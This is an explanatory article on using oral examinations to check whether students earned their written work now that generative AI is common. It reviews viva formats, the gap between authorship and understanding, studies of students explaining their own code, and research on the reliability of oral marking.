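# Oral Examination as a Check on Whether Performance Was Earned

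## What an oral examination is and what it is now asked to do

In an oral examination, or viva voce (viva for short), an examiner asks questions aloud and judges the spoken answers. European universities examined people this way long before they set written papers. Most later moved to written exams, and the viva survived in a few places, such as the doctoral defence and specialist medical qualifications. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, universities have been bringing the viva back, because polished writing no longer shows that the student did the thinking.

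American college instructors now regularly see students who hand in a good essay or a flawless problem set and then cannot explain it, as Gecker (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’*. The teacher then has to work out why the student can't. A chatbot or a friend may have written the work, or the student may have written every word three weeks ago and gone blank in front of a professor. About a century of measurement research bears on whether live questioning can tell these cases apart, though researchers did most of it for other purposes.

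### The main forms

The traditional viva has no script. Davis and Karunathilake, in *The place of the oral examination in today's assessment systems*, a 2005 commentary on medical education, describe one or more examiners who "fire questions" at a candidate across a table, away from any patient. The examiners choose the topics as they go and decide how hard to press and how much to help. Supporters value this freedom because it lets an examiner pursue a weak answer until the candidate's knowledge runs out. It also means that two candidates can in effect sit different examinations. Brownlie, in *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating*, cites research in Norwegian secondary schools in which the same examiners asked some pupils fewer than ten questions and others nearly fifty.

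In a structured oral, the examiners set the questions, scenarios and scoring criteria beforehand. In medicine, they usually base it on a clinical case. Every candidate hears about the same patient, answers the same questions, and is marked against a written description of what an acceptable answer contains. One version for Israeli medical students used five standard questions. Standardizing the exam makes candidates easier to compare but leaves examiners less free to follow up on an unexpected remark.

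In a multi-station oral, the candidate goes from one examiner to the next. Each examiner asks about different material and marks alone, and the final result combines the separate marks. Spreading the judgement over several people makes the result considerably more consistent. Geoffrey Norman, a researcher in medical education, recommended this arrangement in 2000 as an affordable way to sample more cases and more examiners, and Davis and Karunathilake endorse it. In one variant, four examiners each question the candidate for 20 minutes.

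In a thesis defence, examiners who have read the candidate's thesis ask the candidate to justify it. They might ask why the candidate chose a method, what the third chapter proves, or how the argument would survive the opposite result. British students mostly know the viva in this form. According to guidance from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2025), Britain has traditionally relied on written assessment and used orals mainly for doctorates, while some other European systems use them widely.

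The newest form, or at least the one spreading fastest, is a short interview about submitted work, like a thesis defence scaled down for an ordinary course. Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell University, has students hand in written problem sets and then sign up for 20 minutes of questioning on them. Brownlie proposes a lighter version for a history essay. The student submits an annotated draft with a reference list, then spends five minutes explaining why they used a particular source, what one notable revision changed and how any AI help shaped the argument.

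The "interactive oral" is a closely related format in which the examiner plays a part in a realistic scenario and the student has to respond in role. The *Interactive Orals Guide* contrasts this with the traditional viva, where students answer questions to defend their work, and recommends interactive orals where teachers worry about authenticity.

### Grading a person and checking a piece of work

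Examiners use these formats for two purposes that people easily confuse. In grading, the examiner wants to know how competent the candidate is. In checking, the examiner wants to know whether the candidate earned the credit for an existing piece of work. Performance is unearned when the person credited did not do the work, does not understand it, or both.

Poor answers have different consequences when an oral examination is used to assess a candidate and when it is used to check written work. In an oral examination for a medical qualification, there is no essay to compare with the answers, so poor answers just mean a low mark. In a check, the examiner has to explain why a student who submitted a good essay answered poorly, and the outcome may be an accusation. Many British universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating*, retain the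 viva primarily to investigate suspected misconduct in written work, so a student invited to one may already be under suspicion.

Most of the measurement research concerns grading. The studies that Davis and Karunathilake review compare viva marks with marks from other examinations, candidates' personality scores, and the marks that other examiners would have given. These comparisons can show that a mark is unstable or depends on the wrong things, but not how often an examiner correctly identifies a person who did not write the essay. The present revival is mostly about checking, so it relies on evidence gathered for a different task. Some of that evidence applies well to checking, since an examiner who cannot grade consistently will probably not accuse consistently either, but some of it may not.

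Medical examiners improved the oral largely by asking every candidate the same questions. A teacher checking thirty different essays cannot do that, because a question about the source on page four makes sense only to the student who cited it. The teacher can still ask every student the same kind of question, and Brownlie recommends agreed, consistent prompts for follow-ups.

In practice, teachers mix the two jobs. Schaffer and his teaching assistants no longer grade the written problem sets, only the oral defence, which he describes to Gecker as "incentivizing" students to do the work, or at least to understand it well enough to explain it. Because the problem set carries no marks, nobody has to decide who wrote it, which is the hardest part of checking. A student who copied the answers and then learned them does as well as one who worked them out, and Schaffer seems content with that. At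 the University of Pennsylvania, Emily Hammer pairs papers with oral exams, bans AI from the writing, and tells her class that she cannot enforce the ban. She expects that students who did not write their papers will find defending them very stressful. The prospect of that stress is a deterrent, and it could work even if her questioning were a poor way to detect cheating. Hammer denies that she is trying to prevent cheating and says she worries that students are losing skills.

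### From disputation to written papers

Students in medieval universities learned through lectures and formal disputations, in which a scholar defended a position aloud against objections. Written examinations came much later. *Examining exams* (2023), by the think tank EDSK, dates the first one in English education to a little over 300 years ago. According to Brownlie, they spread because they were easier to run as student numbers grew. Two hundred vivas take weeks, but one invigilator can watch that many students write at the same time.

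Medicine kept the oral for longer and studied it, but mostly gave it up in the United States. Norman wrote in 2000 that most US boards, which certify medical specialists, had abandoned the oral about thirty years earlier on evidence that, against everyone's intuition, it was "adding little value to the evaluation process". Boards in Britain, Canada and much of the former British Empire kept it. Davis and Karunathilake, who quote Norman, attribute this partly to the benefits that supporters claim for orals, few of which anyone had demonstrated, and partly to the difficulty of breaking with tradition. They call the oral a "rite of passage" that binds the members of the British medical colleges. They concluded that the traditional oral had probably not been shown to be fit for high-stakes examinations.

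The boards' experience is partly a warning that universities are reviving something the experts discarded. But the boards were considering what an oral adds to a supervised written examination, where authorship is already known. For a university that has relied on take-home essays, the oral would supplement a document of unknown origin, and it could add a great deal even if Norman was entirely right. The boards' experience bears more directly on a third option, the closed-book written paper, which also keeps chatbots out and takes far less of an examiner's time. However, examiners cannot use a closed-book paper to question students about the essay they handed in last week.

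### The revival

The viva's return began before ChatGPT. Some American colleges moved towards orals during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they worried about cheating in online exams, and Huihui Qi, an engineering professor at the University of California, San Diego, started a three-year study of how to run them at scale. Generative AI then made the problem bigger. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025), a proposal for software that simulates a viva, identifies the most exposed courses as those that relied on coursework to take on more students than they could invigilate.

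In March 2026 Gecker described "a small but growing number" of American universities training their staff to examine orally. At Cornell, a professor of religious studies has replaced the final exam with 30-minute conversations, and an engineering professor gives each of 180 students a four-minute mock interview. New York University has tried an AI voice as the examiner. These examples are individual courses, often the work of one determined teacher, so they do not show how common the practice is. Oral exams also take a lot of time. Four minutes each for 180 students comes to 12 hours. Schaffer's class has 70 students, so one round of 20-minute defences takes more than 23 hours, and he and his assistants hold several rounds a semester. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reported a similar turn in Europe, where deans worried about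 students falling into "cognitive surrender".

The Office for Students regulates England's universities and can fine them or remove them from its register. Between June and September 2026, it and Advance HE, an organisation that works on university teaching, gathered the views of more than 300 students and staff. In *Making AI work for students* (2026), which the Office for Students published on 11 November, the two bodies concluded that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge that the assessment is meant to test. Detection software does not reliably catch them, and a university usually cannot establish for certain whether a student followed its rules on AI. In a blog post with the same title, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), directors of the two organisations, cite a survey finding that 94 per cent of students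 use generative AI in assessed work. That figure includes uses that universities allow, so it is weak evidence of how much work is unearned.

The regulator's preferred remedy is "secure" assessment, held in conditions that keep AI out. Its research summary mentions closed-book exams and presentations, and its guidance lists "presentations, vivas (oral examinations), performance-based assessments" (quoted in Wright and Ji, 2026, *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*). The guidance is a recommendation, and no university has to hold vivas. The University of Bath, which Fleming and Harrison-Graves hold up as an example, sorts its assessments into two lanes, one closed and free of AI and the other designed on the assumption that students will use it.

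Not everyone welcomed the advice. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argued that protecting the integrity of assessment does not require scrapping coursework and going back to traditional exams. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, went further in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), calling such exams a poor test of students' skills. McVitty (2026), writing for the policy site Wonkhe in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for*, found the regulator's case indisputable but wanted more help with putting it into practice, since most universities have little money to spend on getting it right.

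### Some terms from measurement

The guidance rests on an older rule with legal force. The Office for Students' *Securing student success* sets out a condition of registration that requires every assessment in an English university to be "valid and reliable". Researchers who study examinations use both words in much the same way, and add a few others.

Suppose twenty students each hand in a statistics project. Four of the projects are unearned because a chatbot did the analysis and the student cannot follow it. The teacher talks to each student for five minutes and flags five, including three of the four with unearned projects. The fourth gets through, which is a false pass. The other two flagged students did their own work and understood it but now face an accusation, so each is a false fail. Both kinds of mistake are plausible because, as Brownlie points out, a student can use AI to rehearse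 convincing answers, and another who wrote every word may freeze.

If a colleague listens to recordings of the same twenty conversations and independently flags a quite different five students, the result depends on who is listening. Reliability is the degree to which results would repeat with another examiner, with other questions or on another day. Researchers express it as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect repetition.

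If the colleague instead picks exactly the same five, that is reassuring, but both of them may have flagged the students who hesitated or were speaking their second language. The quality a test is meant to measure is its construct, which here is understanding of the analysis, not fluency. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular use of a result, so a test can be valid for one use and not for another. The same five-minute conversation might be good evidence of how well a student presents but bad evidence for a charge of cheating.

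The regulator requires assessments to be valid and reliable, and a viva can improve validity while harming reliability. The student answers in person without a chatbot, so the result should be better evidence of what they know. But every student has a different conversation, and one of the regulator's examples of a possibly unreliable assessment is a set of projects on different topics where students received unequal marks for equal achievement.

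Readers know which four projects in the imaginary class were unearned, but a real teacher doesn't have this information and seldom gets it afterwards. Students who wrongly pass keep their marks, and an honest student who froze and cannot prove authorship looks to the examiner just like one who cheated.

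## Unearned performance: work not done versus work not understood

A student can do a piece of work without understanding it, or understand a piece of work without having done it. Performance is earned only when the student both did the work and understands it.

| Case | How it can happen | Earned? | Likely answers under questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done and understood | The student worked out the analysis and can follow it | Yes | Good, unless nerves, language or forgetting get in the way |
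| Done but not understood | The student copied a template's steps or tinkered until the result looked right | No | Poor on reasons, perhaps good on details |
| Not done but understood | A friend or chatbot wrote it, and the student studied it or already knew the subject | No | Good |
| Neither done nor understood | The student handed in someone else's work without studying it | No | Poor |

Performance can be unearned without being dishonest. A beginner who changes a program at random until it passes its tests has broken no rule, but gets credit for knowledge they don't have. A student who submits a chatbot's essay and understands it thoroughly may have broken a rule, depending on the course.

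As the last column shows, how well students answer tends to depend on whether they understand the work, regardless of who wrote it. Questioning can therefore catch ghostwriting only to the extent that authors understand their work and other people don't.

### Why authorship is harder to reach

An oral examination can test understanding directly. When a student explains why she reported a median instead of a mean, she is using the ability the examiner wants to assess, although the examiner still has to generalize from a few answers. Authorship is a past event, so the examiner has to infer it. People usually understand what they write, so a student who doesn't understand the work probably didn't write it. That inference is weak if authors often fail to understand their own work, or if other people can easily learn to understand it.

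Some teachers count this as an advantage. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of a workshop on computing assessment, describes live assessment as "robust to how the submitted artifact was produced". But if the result does not depend on how the student produced the work, it cannot show how they produced it.

Examiners can test for authorship by asking about things that only the author is likely to know, such as an abandoned first attempt. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes software that used this idea to question 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University about their own code. The students were allowed to use AI to write the code, and they typed their answers. The software scored each answer for understanding and separately rated how much the student sounded like the code's author. A student could score low for understanding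 by defending a design choice wrongly, but still rate as the likely author by giving details that only someone who had worked on the code would know. Staff saw the authorship ratings, which did not affect grades.

Two cases from the course show how the ratings can diverge. One student's code showed strong signs of being machine-generated: the same pattern in four files and no traces of development. The student still explained it step by step and scored 92, and the software recorded authorship as established. Another student could not explain a command that stops a loop in their own script, claimed the loop kept running, and then said they had not written that line. This student scored 69, with authorship not established.

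"Established" is too strong for the first student, because someone who had carefully studied a chatbot's code could have given the same explanation. In the second case, the strongest evidence was close to a confession, which examiners can't count on getting. The software recorded authorship as not established in 19 of 461 examinations, and nobody independently checked who had written the code. The course described in *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026) is more careful. Its staff treat the step after a sampled interview as "an investigation, not a finding" and look at the submission history and similarities to other code.

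### Understanding as a set of abilities

Examiners need a working definition of understanding that they can test. Four abilities cover most of what understanding involves: explaining why something is so, applying it to a new case, predicting the effect of a change, and finding an error.

*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) describes an exercise in which beginners had to write a program that prints a countdown from 5 to 0 and then "Lift off!", for each of three rockets. The solution puts one loop inside another. The outer loop goes through the rockets, and the inner one counts down. A student who understands the program can explain why "Lift off!" belongs outside the inner loop, predict that moving it inside would print it six times per rocket, adapt the program to pause at 3, and spot the mistake in a version that stops at 1.

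A person can have one of these abilities without the others. An explanation is the easiest to prepare, since a chatbot will supply one on request. Storey (2026), in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, wants thesis examiners to ask fewer confirmatory questions, which candidates can answer by repeating what they have memorized, and more exploratory ones. Prediction is harder to fake, and people who know what a program is for can still mispredict its output. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners predicted a program's output from a description of the problem and again from AI-written code. At least once, 29 of the 32 participants made the same prediction both times when the code did something else.

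The philosopher Alison Hills gives a similar account in *Understanding Why* (2016). For Hills, a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this in similar cases with slightly different reasons. Someone who has only heard the right explanation from a reliable source may know why it is so without having these abilities. Many students who have asked a chatbot are in this position. Hills does not list finding errors, but that ability seems to follow from the others, since spotting a planted mistake means seeing that the altered reasons no longer lead to the conclusion.

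One objection is that these abilities are only signs of understanding. On this view, understanding is an inner grasp of how things fit together, which produces the abilities. A student too nervous to speak still understands her essay. Someone who had memorized answers to every question the examiner happened to ask would seem to have the abilities but understand nothing. Defenders of the ability view can reply that the nervous student still has the ability but can't use it at the time, just as a swimmer keeps the ability to swim while asleep, and that the memorizer would fail on the first unexpected question.

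The dispute matters little to an examiner of human students, who either way hears a few answers and infers something more general. It matters more when language models are questioned about their own code, because a sign that is reliable in people may not be reliable in a system that learned to answer in a different way.

### Hard cases

Suppose a student buys an essay on the causes of the First World War and then studies it, and the books behind it, until she can defend every claim. Her performance is unearned because she didn't do the work, but she will pass a viva. This matters little if the mark is only for knowing about the war's causes, but if it is also for finding sources and building an argument, she gets credit for abilities that nobody tested.

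Sarne and colleagues argue that preparing by having a chatbot explain the code "is itself study of the code". Their examiner also asks what would happen if conditions changed, which a prepared explanation is unlikely to cover. Their argument seems right about understanding, but studying the code does not make the student its author. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, addresses both understanding and authorship by pairing oral defences of AI-assisted code with in-class coding quizzes without AI. He strips the comments from the code before the defence so that students cannot read the explanation off the page.

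Whether a student earned credit for an essay depends on what they understood when they handed it in, because forgetting it later doesn't make the credit unearned. A viva checks that understanding only afterwards, so a student who wrote an essay honestly in October may have forgotten too much to explain it in January.

Examiners can reduce the problem by questioning students soon after they finish and showing them their work. Sarne and colleagues displayed the code during questioning and told the software not to mark an answer below 4 out of 5 just because the student forgot a variable name. Memory is still some evidence of how a student worked. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 22 of 26 students who programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, against 14 of 29 who had AI help. Judging by recall alone would therefore have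 misclassified students in both groups.

Whether a student who used an AI system did the work, having made every decision and being able to defend it, depends on the assignment. If the assignment was to design an experiment, and the student chose the design, rejected the alternatives and checked the result, then the student did the work, even if the AI system wrote the text. If the assignment was to practice writing prose, the student didn't do it. For computational physics, Engelhardt lists what a scientist can't hand over: posing the problem, choosing the physical model, predicting the result, specifying the checks and taking final responsibility. An examiner could ask about each of these, but a student who accepted a chatbot's choice without thinking and worked out a justification the night before would sound much the same. Drafts and saved versions are better evidence of who decided what.

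Finally, some skilled people can't put their skill into words. As Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell". A programmer may write good code, adapt it and fix it, but explain it badly. On the account above, that programmer has most of the abilities that make up understanding but lacks the one an oral examination relies on most. The examiner can instead ask for a demonstration, such as correcting a planted error. Other people can talk convincingly about work they can't do, like the sociologist who passed as a physicist. Lehtinen and colleagues argue that programmers need to be able to describe their programs as well as understand them. If a course teaches that skill, a bad explanation is a fair reason for a lower mark, though it is still poor evidence that someone else wrote the code.

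### Students questioned about their own programs

The best evidence on how often people don't understand work they submitted comes from programming, where a computer can confirm that the work is correct before anyone asks about it.

The 2021 study by Lehtinen and colleagues took place in an open online course in Finland that taught basic JavaScript programming. The course was meant for working adults, and degree students at Finnish universities could not enrol. In autumn 2020, 146 students answered the enrolment survey and 125 agreed to take part in the research. In three exercises, students submitted a program to automatic tests and then typed short answers to two or three questions about it. Any answer earned the same few points, so students had little reason to cheat or to try very hard.

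In the first exercise, students wrote a function that joins a musical note to a number, turning "G" and 4 into "G4". They then had to name the function's two parameters (the slots that receive its inputs), say where the values came from during a test, and explain the difference between returning a value and printing it. The second exercise was the rocket countdown, with a question about what each loop was for. In the third, students aiming above a pass programmed an on-screen piano that recorded the notes a user clicked. They had to explain which parts of the program ran when the page opened, which ran at a click, and how the program stored the notes.

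One researcher sorted every answer by theme, with a category for incorrect or irrelevant ones. A second researcher sorted 18 per cent of the answers again, and the two agreed 86 per cent of the time. The marking was lenient, since vague and incomplete answers counted as correct.

About a third of the students still struggled. Of the 82 who answered in the first exercise, only 5 per cent got the parameter names wrong, but 33 per cent could not say where the values came from, and 28 per cent could not explain returning and printing. Slightly under a third missed a question about the countdown, and several claimed that the inner loop prints "Lift off!". About half of the 33 who answered in the piano exercise missed at least one question.

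Students who gave wrong answers in the first exercise tended to do worse later. Among students whose programs had passed every test, the 45 who answered all the questions correctly earned a median of 98 per cent of the exercise points in the next four chapters, while the 27 who missed at least one earned a median of 50 per cent. Towards the end of the course, the median share of exercises attempted was 75 per cent in the first group and 33 per cent in the second. The gaps were smaller after the countdown exercise and could have been due to chance, and the piano exercise had too few students to test. Students who had taken programming courses before tended to answer better, so correct answers may partly reflect experience.

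Nobody independently verified who had written the programs. The researchers mention that students can get a working program by guessing or copying, so the third who struggled may include both students who wrote their own program without fully understanding it and students who copied. They did the work two years before ChatGPT appeared, but they could still have copied from a friend or a website. One student commented that the questions "can kind of check if the student completed the task him/herself", but we can't tell from this study whether they do.

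Lehtinen and colleagues also note that in earlier research, about a third of introductory students failed to explain small programs written by someone else. The students and questions were different, so the comparison is rough. But if writing a program reliably led students to understand it, they should have done noticeably better at explaining programs they had written themselves.

Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, repeated the exercise in spring 2021 with 291 engineering students taking their second programming course at Aalto University. The students wrote a program to average daily rainfall while ignoring invalid entries. Software then generated two or three multiple-choice questions from each student's program. The questions asked which words were variable names, from which line the program could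 jump to its error-handling code, and what a particular line was for. Although the questions were deliberately simple, 79 students (27 per cent) got at least one wrong.

The wrong answers behind that figure look scattered, with little sign that a distinct 27 per cent of students couldn't follow their own programs. The 79 students gave 88 wrong answers, so at least 70 of them missed only one question. If the wrong answers had fallen on students at random, about 80 students would have missed at least one, which is very close to the actual 79. This is a reason for caution about treating one wrong answer as grounds for an accusation. Not all the mistakes were careless, though. Students who got the jump or the purpose of a line wrong finished the course with fewer points, while mistakes about variable names had no detectable link to points.

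The researchers again did not verify authorship, and nobody interviewed the students about why they answered as they did. The researchers accept that plagiarism could have produced some of the wrong answers. They also expected any student who had mastered the first course to be able to answer questions about someone else's program correctly.

### When students use AI

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to establishing who wrote the code by controlling how people wrote it. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses with either an AI agent that edited the program directly or an AI chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets. Students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own program, mostly without seeing it. They had to recognize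 parts of it, say what a piece of code was for, and predict what would happen if it changed.

The agent's users finished faster and with more accurate programs, but their understanding of those programs was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in questions about predicting the effect of a change. This is a problem for examiners who hope that "what if" questions will expose people who delegated the work. Students who already knew more about web programming also understood their programs better, whichever tool they had. A poor answer could therefore come from a student who delegated the code or from a weak student who wrote it.

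The gap was smaller when people looked for errors. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program unaided and another with a chatbot, then search both for planted mistakes. On average, they found 11 per cent more mistakes in the code they had written themselves and were 20 per cent faster. This difference is modest, so many people who had prompted a chatbot probably did as well as many who had written the code.

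AI help does not always reduce understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application. The students passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests with GitHub Copilot and 4.2 without it, but their comprehension scores were similar (7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution and scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension. After writing some code, the students who understood more went back to look at it about 11 times on average, compared with about twice for the others. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) likewise reports no significant effect of AI help on how accurately people understood code. Both experiments tested people mainly on code that the researchers had supplied, which is quite different from explaining a program they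 had submitted as their own.

At Bar-Ilan, where the whole class could use AI, the quality of students' code had almost stopped distinguishing them. In one exercise, 99.4 per cent of the examined students scored at least 90 on the automatic tests, but their scores for explaining the same code ranged from 15 to 93. In the exercise Sarne and colleagues used for their main analysis, explanation scores had no detectable correlation with code quality (−0.07) but a moderate one with students' overall degree grades (0.42). No human examiner marked the same students for comparison, and degree grades reflect many things besides understanding one program.

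Questioning can also change what students do beforehand. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory course at Utah State University that lifted its ban on AI and required a 15-minute interview about every assignment, worth 70 per cent of the assignment's mark. The 96 students pasted in 68 per cent of their code, up from 61 per cent in the previous year's class. Their scores on the same supervised exams did not differ significantly from the earlier class's, and they spent about as long on the assignments. The course also moved its lectures to video that year, so the interviews may not fully explain these results. But 90 per cent of the students surveyed said the interviews had motivated them to understand their code, and rereading it was one of the main ways they prepared.

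## Reliability: would another examiner or other questions give the same verdict?

Researchers have several ways of checking whether the result of an oral examination would repeat, and these give very different numbers. Some compare the marks of two examiners who watched the same conversation. Some examine the same person twice, with different examiners. Others compare how one person does on different problems. People call all of these "reliability", but agreement between two examiners at one conversation is the easiest to measure and usually gives the highest figure.

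### Two examiners, one conversation

The American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology once compared the grades of paired examiners over a full year of its oral examination. Each of the 1,422 candidates took two examinations, and two examiners watched each one and independently graded it as a pass, a fail or a "condition" in between. According to *Reliability of the Part II Board Certification Examination in Psychiatry*, the pairs agreed completely in 67 per cent of examinations, disagreed slightly in 26 per cent and disagreed seriously in 7 per cent, or about 200 examinations. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.55.

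Agreement between anesthesiology examiners was somewhat better in one study and much worse in another. In *Consistency, Inter-rater Reliability, and Validity of 441 Consecutive Mock Oral Examinations*, examiners of 190 trainees agreed on pass or fail 84 per cent of the time, with a coefficient of 0.68. In *Poor inter-rater reliability on mock anesthesia oral examinations*, six experienced American and Canadian examiners independently graded videotapes of 25 trainees. Their weighted kappa was 0.17. It rose to 0.28 when the trainees took another examination six weeks later, but the increase could have been due to chance.

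Part of the gap may exist because examiners at the same table can pick up each other's reactions, unlike people watching a videotape alone. But the videotape study was small, and judging a recording is a different task from questioning someone.

### The same person examined twice

In 1935 Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes published an inquiry into British examinations. One of their experiments tested the viva that the Civil Service used to judge candidates' "alertness, intelligence, and general outlook". They gathered graduates whose universities had certified them as suitable for the Home Civil Service and offered a prize to the best candidate. Every candidate appeared before two independent boards. Each board settled on a mark by discussion or, if its members couldn't agree, averaged their individual marks.

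The boards disagreed badly. The Spectator's *The Examiners Examined* (1936) reported that the first board's top candidate came 13th with the second, and the second board's top candidate came 11th with the first. The two boards' marks for the same candidate differed by an average of 37 out of 300, and in the worst case by 92. Individual members differed by as much as 140. They disagreed even though both boards had received the fullest possible details about every candidate, as Hartog wrote in *An Examination of Examinations*, a letter to the magazine.

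The Spectator gives neither the number of candidates, which must have been at least 13, nor the correlation between the boards, so its result can't be compared with the coefficients in later studies. The rankings also make the disagreement look larger than the marks do. Universities had already vouched for every candidate, and when candidates' marks are close together, a modest difference can move someone ten places. An average gap of an eighth of the scale is still large for an examination that decides careers.

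Other early interview studies were more encouraging. Vernon (1949), in *Personnel Selection in the British Forces*, put Hartog and Rhodes among the investigators whose results made the interview look practically worthless, but also listed several experiments with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. In one, two interviewers separately saw the same schoolboys for a minute each, and their ratings correlated at 0.51. The best result came from the US Coast Guard, where a psychiatrist and two psychologists separately interviewed 536 officer candidates and their judgements correlated at 0.81 and 0.86. Vernon attributed this to the interviewers' psychological training and their clear agreement on what they were looking for.

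A much larger body of evidence on job interviews shows that interviewers agree more when they interview someone together than when they do so separately. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Howes and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 coefficients covering 32,428 people. Agreement averaged 0.74 between interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 between interviewers who saw the same person separately.

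Two examiners on the same panel can agree on a verdict that a different question might have changed. Suppose a candidate has revised everything except kidney disease, and the question is about kidney disease. Both examiners hear her flounder and fail her, but they might have agreed just as fully to pass her if the question had been about the liver. If she has a bad day or misunderstands a question, that affects both marks too, so comparing them shows only how differently the examiners judge the same answers. Comparing marks from separate interviews also captures error from the choice of questions and from how the candidate performs on the day.

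Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996), in *Content specificity and oral certification examinations*, found the same pattern in a real qualifying examination, the 1992 internal medicine orals of the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada. The orals had a morning and an afternoon session. Examiners agreed acceptably with each other, but candidates' morning and afternoon results correlated at only 0.30 to 0.47. The reliability of the whole examination was between 0.57 and 0.69.

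Turnbull and colleagues presumed that the cause was case specificity, which means that doing well on one problem only weakly predicts doing well on the next. A doctor who reasons expertly about chest pain may be mediocre on rashes, because the reasoning depends on knowledge of the particular disease. This explanation is likely, but a change of examiner between sessions would also lower the correlation. To separate the two, researchers need a way to measure each source of error.

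### Where the differences between marks come from

Generalizability theory, or G theory, provides one. Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, explain it with an idea from wartime radar. The operator wants to see enemy aircraft (the signal) through everything else on the screen (the noise). In an examination, the signal is the real difference in competence between candidates, and the noise is every other reason why their marks differ. Reliability is the signal's share of the total:

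reliability = signal ÷ (signal + noise)

Both quantities are variances, which measure how widely marks spread. If the signal and the noise are equally large, reliability is 0.5.

The theory then separates the sources of noise. One examiner may mark everybody harder than another, which is a difference in severity. One case may be harder for everybody. A candidate may also do unusually well with a particular examiner or on a particular case. These last two effects are called interactions, and they are harder to correct than severity. If Dr Jones always marks five points low, the university can add five points, but it can't make a similar correction when Dr Jones and Dr Smith disagree about which students are good.

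Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017), in *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, carried out this analysis on a viva for osteopathy students in Australia. Fifteen students went round five stations of ten minutes each. At every station a different examiner took them through a different patient's history and marked their answers to the same eleven questions, such as what diagnoses they were considering and what they would do if the treatment failed. The variance in the marks divided up like this:

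| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some students are better overall | 9.5% |
| Some examiners are harsher, or their cases are harder | 18.4% |
| Some students do better with certain examiners or cases | 21.0% |
| Some questions are harder | 7.3% |
| Some students do better on certain questions | 2.0% |
| Some examiners mark certain questions harder | 4.2% |
| Everything else, including random error | 37.6% |

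Less than a tenth of the variance came from what the examination was meant to measure. Averaging over stations helps, because a harsh examiner at one may offset a lenient one at another. With five stations, the two shares that depend on the examiner and case fall from 39.4% together to a fifth of that, or 7.9%. The shares that also depend on the question fall to about 0.8%, since each student answered 55 questions. Question difficulty adds no noise, because everyone answered the same questions. That leaves noise of about 8.7% against a signal of about 9.7%, which gives a reliability of 0.53.

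Each examiner used only one case, so nobody can say for certain whether the examiners were harsh or the cases were hard. Vaughan and colleagues think harsh examiners are the more likely explanation, since earlier work had found the cases similar in difficulty. The examiners had a manual, a training video and a 90-minute session beforehand, but they also taught the students, and what they already knew of them may have influenced the marks. Fifteen volunteers are too few to estimate any of these percentages precisely.

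In the same study, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the parts of a test agree with each other, was 0.88 for the eleven questions on the mark sheet. Students who scored well on one question tended to score well on the others. But the same examiner marked those answers in the same ten minutes about the same patient, so a high alpha doesn't rule out a quite different result with another examiner or patient.

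A study's design can also hide differences between examiners entirely. Sabqat, Ain and Khan (2026), in *Validity and Reliability of SCOPE (Structured Comprehensive Oral Problem-based Examination)*, tested a structured viva on 37 final-year medical students in Pakistan, who each answered questions on two problems. Differences between students made up 48 per cent of the variance, five times the share in the osteopathy viva, and reliability for pass-or-fail decisions was 0.70. But each student met only one of the four examiners, so if an examiner was generous, the analysis counted that generosity as the students' ability. Sabqat and colleagues acknowledge that they left examiner differences out. Their 0.70 is therefore probably too high an estimate of how reliable the decisions would be with another examiner.

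### Adding examiners and cases

If averaging reduces noise, a university can work out how much examining it needs. The Spearman-Brown formula, which is older than G theory, does this from a single number. If one examination has reliability r, then k examinations of the same sort, averaged together, have a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Davis and Karunathilake quote figures that D. B. Swanson published in 1987 for orals in which candidates acted out their part in a case. Reliability was 0.45 with the same examiner for all four cases, 0.69 with a different examiner for each of the four, and 0.82 with a different examiner for each of eight. Going from four cases to eight doubles the examination, so k is 2. The formula then gives 2 × 0.69 ÷ (1 + 0.69) = 0.82, which matches Swanson's figure.

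It also fits the osteopathy viva, where a reliability of 0.53 with five stations implies 0.18 for a single station. Reaching 0.80, a common minimum for decisions with serious consequences, would take eighteen stations, the same number Vaughan and colleagues calculated. Each student would then face three hours of questioning.

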